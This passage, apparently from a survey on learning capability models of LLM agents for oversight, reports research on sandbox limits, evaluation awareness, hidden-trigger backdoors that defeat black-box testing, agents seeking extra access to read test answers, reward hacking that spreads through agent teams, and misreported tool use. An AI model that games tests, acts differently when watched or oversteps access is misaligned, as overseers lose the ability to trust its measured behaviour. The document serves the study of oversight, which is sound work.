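A more serious limitation is that a sandbox can restore only what is inside it. If the agent emails the subscribers or writes to a remote database, DeltaBox cannot undo this. Dong and colleagues suggest getting the remote service to cooperate, compensating for the effect with further actions, or holding back outputs. For the file store, the tester could keep all emails in a queue and delete them after each run. DeltaBox also doesn't restore files outside the task's own folder. An agent that wrote a note there could read it in the next run, so the runs would no longer be independent. The same would happen if the agent's long-term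 memory were on a provider's server.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes another system that can return an agent to an earlier state. It does not restore outside services either, but it keeps its record of external effects when it restores the agent. This is useful for oversight because the restored files would not show, for example, that the agent had sent an email.

Some agents also try to get around a sandbox's restrictions. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on five simulated office services, reports that agents tried to gain more access than the test allowed. The designers had restricted access to the task files so that agents could not read the answers. A tester who relies on a sandbox has to check that the agent has not changed the test.

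### Software that comes close

The assumptions fit best when an agent acts through a fixed set of tools on a database that the tester controls. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) replicates four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The database tables define the types of object and their properties, so nobody has to invent that part of the vocabulary. Every run starts from the same state. The software redirects the agent's network traffic to the replicas, so effects that would have been remote happen locally, where the tester can observe and reset them.

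AppWorld, as *ProST* (2025) describes it, offers a similar environment with nine simulated apps and 750 tasks. Other settings meet fewer of the assumptions:

| Setting | Objects and predicates | Observable state | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools over a replica database | Mostly given by the tables | Complete for the replica | Exact |
| Code in a sandbox without network access | Files are easy to list, but their contents need interpretation | Complete as raw data | Exact if the snapshot covers all files and memory |
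| Shell with network access | No fixed limit | Local part only | Local part only |
| Browser on the live web | No fixed limit | Only what pages display | Not possible |
| Company system with automatic workflows | Given by the tables, but there may be thousands | Partial without audit logs | Difficult |

The last entry draws on the experience of Gupta and colleagues, who used clean-up scripts to search for and delete each task's data. Such a script could miss a record that a hidden workflow had created elsewhere.

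Replicas have gaps too. Pysklo and colleagues aim to match the real services only on the requests that their 224 tasks use, so an agent that tries something unusual may get an unrealistic response. They also leave out notifications, which they consider irrelevant because the agent cannot see them. An overseer who wanted to know whether publishing a file emails its subscribers would have to add notifications to the replica.

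Some effects don't appear in a database. An agent could reveal the ledger's contents in its reply to a user without changing any records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark with 507 business cases, compares the final database with the correct one and also checks requirements that can't be verified from the database alone.

The most useful idea here for an overseer may be how Agent-Diff grades every task. It compares the complete database before and after the run, and fails the agent for any change the task does not explain, apart from fields such as timestamps. An overseer could use the same comparison to look for gaps in a vocabulary. The capability model would still use a few readable predicates, and the software would separately report any change they do not describe.

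If G had saved the password in a new file, this comparison would have revealed the file even if nobody had thought about passwords. But G put the password in the report, and F also changed the report's text, for a good reason. The comparison would flag both runs, and somebody would have to read the two texts to find the difference.

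## When the agent does not behave as the model assumes

Even with a complete vocabulary and a perfect simulator, a capability model could be wrong about an LLM agent. The learning methods assume that the agent follows a fixed policy, behaves the same way in tests as in use, and responds only to the modelled state. Every important outcome also has to be common enough to appear in a limited number of runs.

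### Changes to the agent

A developer can change an LLM agent's language model, its instructions or the software around it.

An agent's harness, the software that runs the language model, can affect its performance more than the model's version does. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 92.3% of tasks in the Claude Code harness and 69.8% in Codex, a difference of 22.5 percentage points. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, solved 79.7% in Claude Code, 12.6 points less than Opus 4.8.

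Safety measurements also vary with the scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared how often models behaved safely in four scaffold configurations. The average gap between the safest and least safe configurations was 27.7 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, 16.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.1 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Some models are much steadier. GLM-5.1's success rate in *PolyWorkBench* varied by less than one point across harnesses. The developer's report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also describes robust performance in eight configurations. An overseer would have to test whether an agent's model is this steady.

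An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) found that compliance depended far more on how a firm had configured the agent than on the choice of model. It warns that good behaviour in a vendor's precisely specified test is weak evidence of how an agent will behave for a user who "described the job in a sentence".

An agent can also change without its operator doing anything. In a small manual check of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure, though randomness could also explain a single failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For a typical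 kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may explain some of this variation.

### Updating an old model

Relearning the whole capability model after every change would take a lot of work. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) presents a more efficient method, DAAISy, which uses the old model and a short record of recent behaviour to decide what to test again.

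DAAISy first looks for entries in the old model that the record contradicts. For example, if the old model requires a backup before publishing, but the agent has published a file without one, DAAISy marks that entry for testing.

Lost abilities are harder to detect because successful runs may not contradict the old model. Suppose the file store can be locked, and after an update the agent can publish only while the store is unlocked. The old model allowed publishing in either state, so every successful publication still fits it.

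To find such changes, DAAISy needs the agent to use as few actions as possible. Suppose the agent must publish the report in a locked store and leave the store locked. The old model predicts that approve, back-up and publish are enough, but the agent now runs approve, back-up, unlock, publish and lock. The two sequences first differ at the third command, where the old plan has publish, so DAAISy marks all the entries for publish. It then tests the marked entries with queries like those of the Agent Interrogation Algorithm and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

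Nayyar and colleagues tested DAAISy on six standard domains, each time with a record of only ten actions. When half of the entries had changed, the average number of queries was as follows:

| Domain | Entries in the model | DAAISy | Agent Interrogation Algorithm | DAAISy's queries as a share of the other's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 402 | 61.0 | 316.0 | 19% |
| Termes | 134 | 27.0 | 115.0 | 23% |
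| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40.0 | 29% |
| Satellite | 50 | 9.0 | 34.0 | 26% |
| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32.0 | 24% |
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15.0 | 43% |

DAAISy needed far fewer queries than the Agent Interrogation Algorithm, which tests every entry, but it can miss changes. If the record gives no sign that an entry has changed, DAAISy keeps the old value. Its models were nearly correct in Gripper and Blocksworld when up to 40% of the entries had changed, and at least 50% correct in every domain when all of them had. An overseer should therefore ask which entries the software has tested since the update.

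DAAISy shares the Agent Interrogation Algorithm's assumptions about the simulator and the environment, and it needs the vocabulary to stay the same. It also requires shortest plans, which is a problem with LLM agents. Agent C already took six steps where three were enough, so a long run would not show that it had lost an ability.

DAAISy also would not detect a change in how often an agent succeeds. A tester would need about 200 runs before the update and 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. It would help to have a way to predict, without this many runs, which tasks the agent now does worse on, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal does this reliably.

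DAAISy is one example of model repair, which *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) defines as refining a given model until it satisfies a set of constraints. A constraint might be that a certain plan must work, because somebody has seen it work, or that another must fail.

Several repairs can satisfy the same constraint. Suppose that running approve and then publish used to fail because there was no back-up, but now works. A single edit could explain this, either removing backed-up(f) from the preconditions of publish or adding it to the effects of approve. A tester could decide between the two by running approve and checking whether a back-up exists. Bercher and colleagues write that there has been too little research on which repaired model to prefer.

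### Behaviour in tests and in use

Repeated testing is useful only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. LLMs can often tell a test from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier behaviour and asked which of the two each record came from. For each kind of traditional test, it classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

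This experiment shows that the model could recognise a test when asked, but doesn't show whether it had considered this during the test. In alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as scheming or cheating, GPT-5.2's reasoning included statements that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

Whether a model mentions that it is being tested is an unreliable guide to whether it recognises the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognised a test more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% versus 12.5%), but it mentioned this spontaneously less often (2.3% versus 11.0%).

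Reading the model's internals does not yet solve this problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that six other models had an internal signal that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, but that this signal was only weakly related to what the models wrote about being tested.

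It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour:

- *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. This is causal evidence, although an explicit note is a stronger signal than a model's own suspicion.
- In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The episodes may have differed in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes. In one case, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated test, then poured the liquid anyway.
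- Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers.
- *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, though it studied the change in behaviour in depth in only one model.

When an agent's behaviour changes during a test, it often seems to become safer, so a model learned from the test would tend to understate the risks. However, the evidence does not show that all test results are misleading.

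An agent can probably recognise capability tests easily. PCML requests isolated facts such as public(ledger), often in states produced by a random walk, without the context a real user would provide. If an agent publishes only the requested file when it suspects a test, but the whole folder otherwise, PCML will learn an accurate model of its behaviour in tests. More queries of the same kind would refine that model without revealing how the agent behaves outside tests.

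Williams and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They take the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and have the new model write the next reply. On three measures of test awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use. For agents with tools, another LLM imitates the tools' responses, using the original run, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. When an LLM judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

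An overseer could similarly start capability tests from real requests in the agent's log. Such tests would be more realistic than PCML's, but they would mostly cover what users already ask for.

### Limits of black-box testing

Vishal Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies the worst case mathematically. (He is not the Srivastava who helped to develop DAAISy.) His theorems concern a model with a hidden switch that certain inputs, called triggers, turn on. On all other inputs, its outputs are identical to those of a safe model. The tester sees only inputs and outputs and wants to estimate the average harm in use, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results depend on four quantities:

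- ε is the largest possible probability of a trigger in a test.
- δ is the smallest possible probability of a trigger in use.
- L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs.
- m is the number of tests.

The first theorem covers passive testers, who draw their inputs independently from a fixed distribution. Whatever method they use to estimate the harm, their expected error for either the safe or the unsafe model will be at least

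(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose a trigger appears in one test in a thousand but in half of all real uses, and that L = 1. After 100 tests, the bound is about 0.113, a large error on a scale from 0 to 1.

This theorem does not apply to the Agent Interrogation Algorithm or PCML, because they choose each query in light of earlier answers. A second theorem covers such adaptive testers, but its bound is much smaller:

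(εL/4) · (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this comes to only 0.000225. The proof spreads the triggers so evenly that no strategy for choosing queries can find them faster than chance. As a result, the triggers are also rare in use, and the bound contains ε instead of δ.

To obtain a large gap for adaptive testers, Srivastava needs an unproven assumption from cryptography that certain mathematical functions are hard to invert. Under this assumption, if the environment in which the model is used holds a secret key that determines the triggers, the triggers can occur in every real use, yet no tester with realistic computing power can reliably distinguish the model from a safe one without the key.

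The theorems are consistent with the guarantees for query-based learners, which apply only to agents without hidden switches that the vocabulary cannot express. The theorems show that, in the worst case, queries alone cannot establish that an agent has no such switch. Srivastava cautions that the results do not imply that ordinary trained models contain one. The size of the input space also matters, because a tester could try all 25 reachable states of the two-file store but not every text that a user might send.

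### Rare outcomes

A test can miss an outcome because it is rare, even if the agent has no hidden switch. If the outcome has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it never occurs in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. PCML repeats each query 25 times, so the chance of missing an outcome with a probability of 1% is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the outcome at least once, a tester needs n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so 299 runs. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

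| Probability in each run | Chance that 25 runs miss it | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 29,956 |

Conversely, 25 runs without an accident rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 11%.

These numbers apply to a single situation. The two-file store has 80 combinations of a reachable state and an unmet intent, so testing each one 299 times would take 23,920 attempts. If an accident had a 1% chance of happening in every combination, the tester could pool the results, and 25 attempts at each would almost certainly reveal it. But pooling would not help much with an accident that happens only when, say, the ledger is approved and the report is already public.

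Even very large samples can mislead if the test conditions are slightly wrong. Williams and colleagues studied "calculator hacking", a habit that began with GPT-5.1, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Their simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. At the actual rate, a tester would need about 8,500 representative runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

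For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling situations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. They note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so a tester of the office agent could begin with runs in which the back-up command fails. However, the tester needs some idea of which situations are risky.

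### Agents in company

Other agents in a system can also affect an agent's behaviour, and testing that agent alone misses their influence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave LLM agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code that treated specific test inputs differently, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

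When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These figures come from teams in which the record developed naturally. In another experiment, Vaid controlled the record and changed only the number of accepted cheats in it. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. A sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted may explain GPT-5.6-luna's high starting rate. In a separate test, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they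 had an empty record and no such sentence.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats in the record cheated anyway. A warning from an honest agent considerably reduced cheating, to 20%, if nothing had yet labelled the cheat as accepted. After acceptance, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Nor did the effect always carry over to new work. Among fresh agents given only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% otherwise. All the tasks involved programming with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the study does not show how often such a chain would start in ordinary use.

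A model learned from an agent working alone would still not capture the change from 7% to 94%. In the office store, an agent might always ask a manager to approve its files during solo tests. If a shared log showed other agents approving their own files and the store accepting those approvals, the agent might start doing the same. None of the store's four predicates describes what other agents have done, so the learned model could not represent this condition. The overseer would need to add a predicate for the contents of the shared log and test several agents together.

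### Capability and disposition

The agents in Vaid's experiments could cheat all along, and the shared record mainly changed whether they did, although some may also have learned how from it. An agent's capability is what it can bring about, and its disposition is what it tends to do in a given situation. A single success shows that an agent can do something, but showing whether it will requires evidence about how often it does so and under what conditions.

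Outcomes alone can hide what an agent is inclined to do. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured both attempted and successful rule violations. In complex scenarios, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases and succeeded in 41%. A capability model that recorded only the final state would contain only the 41% figure. If a developer then gave the agent more reliable tools, violations could rise sharply even though the agent's inclinations had not changed.

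The opposite mistake is to assume that an agent cannot do something because it has not done it. If an agent always asks a manager for approval during tests, the overseer could tell it, in a copy of the store, to publish the report without asking anyone. If the agent succeeds, the overseer knows it can publish without approval, but still has to estimate how often it would do so without being told to. If the agent refuses, the overseer has learned something about its disposition, but not whether it could have published the report.
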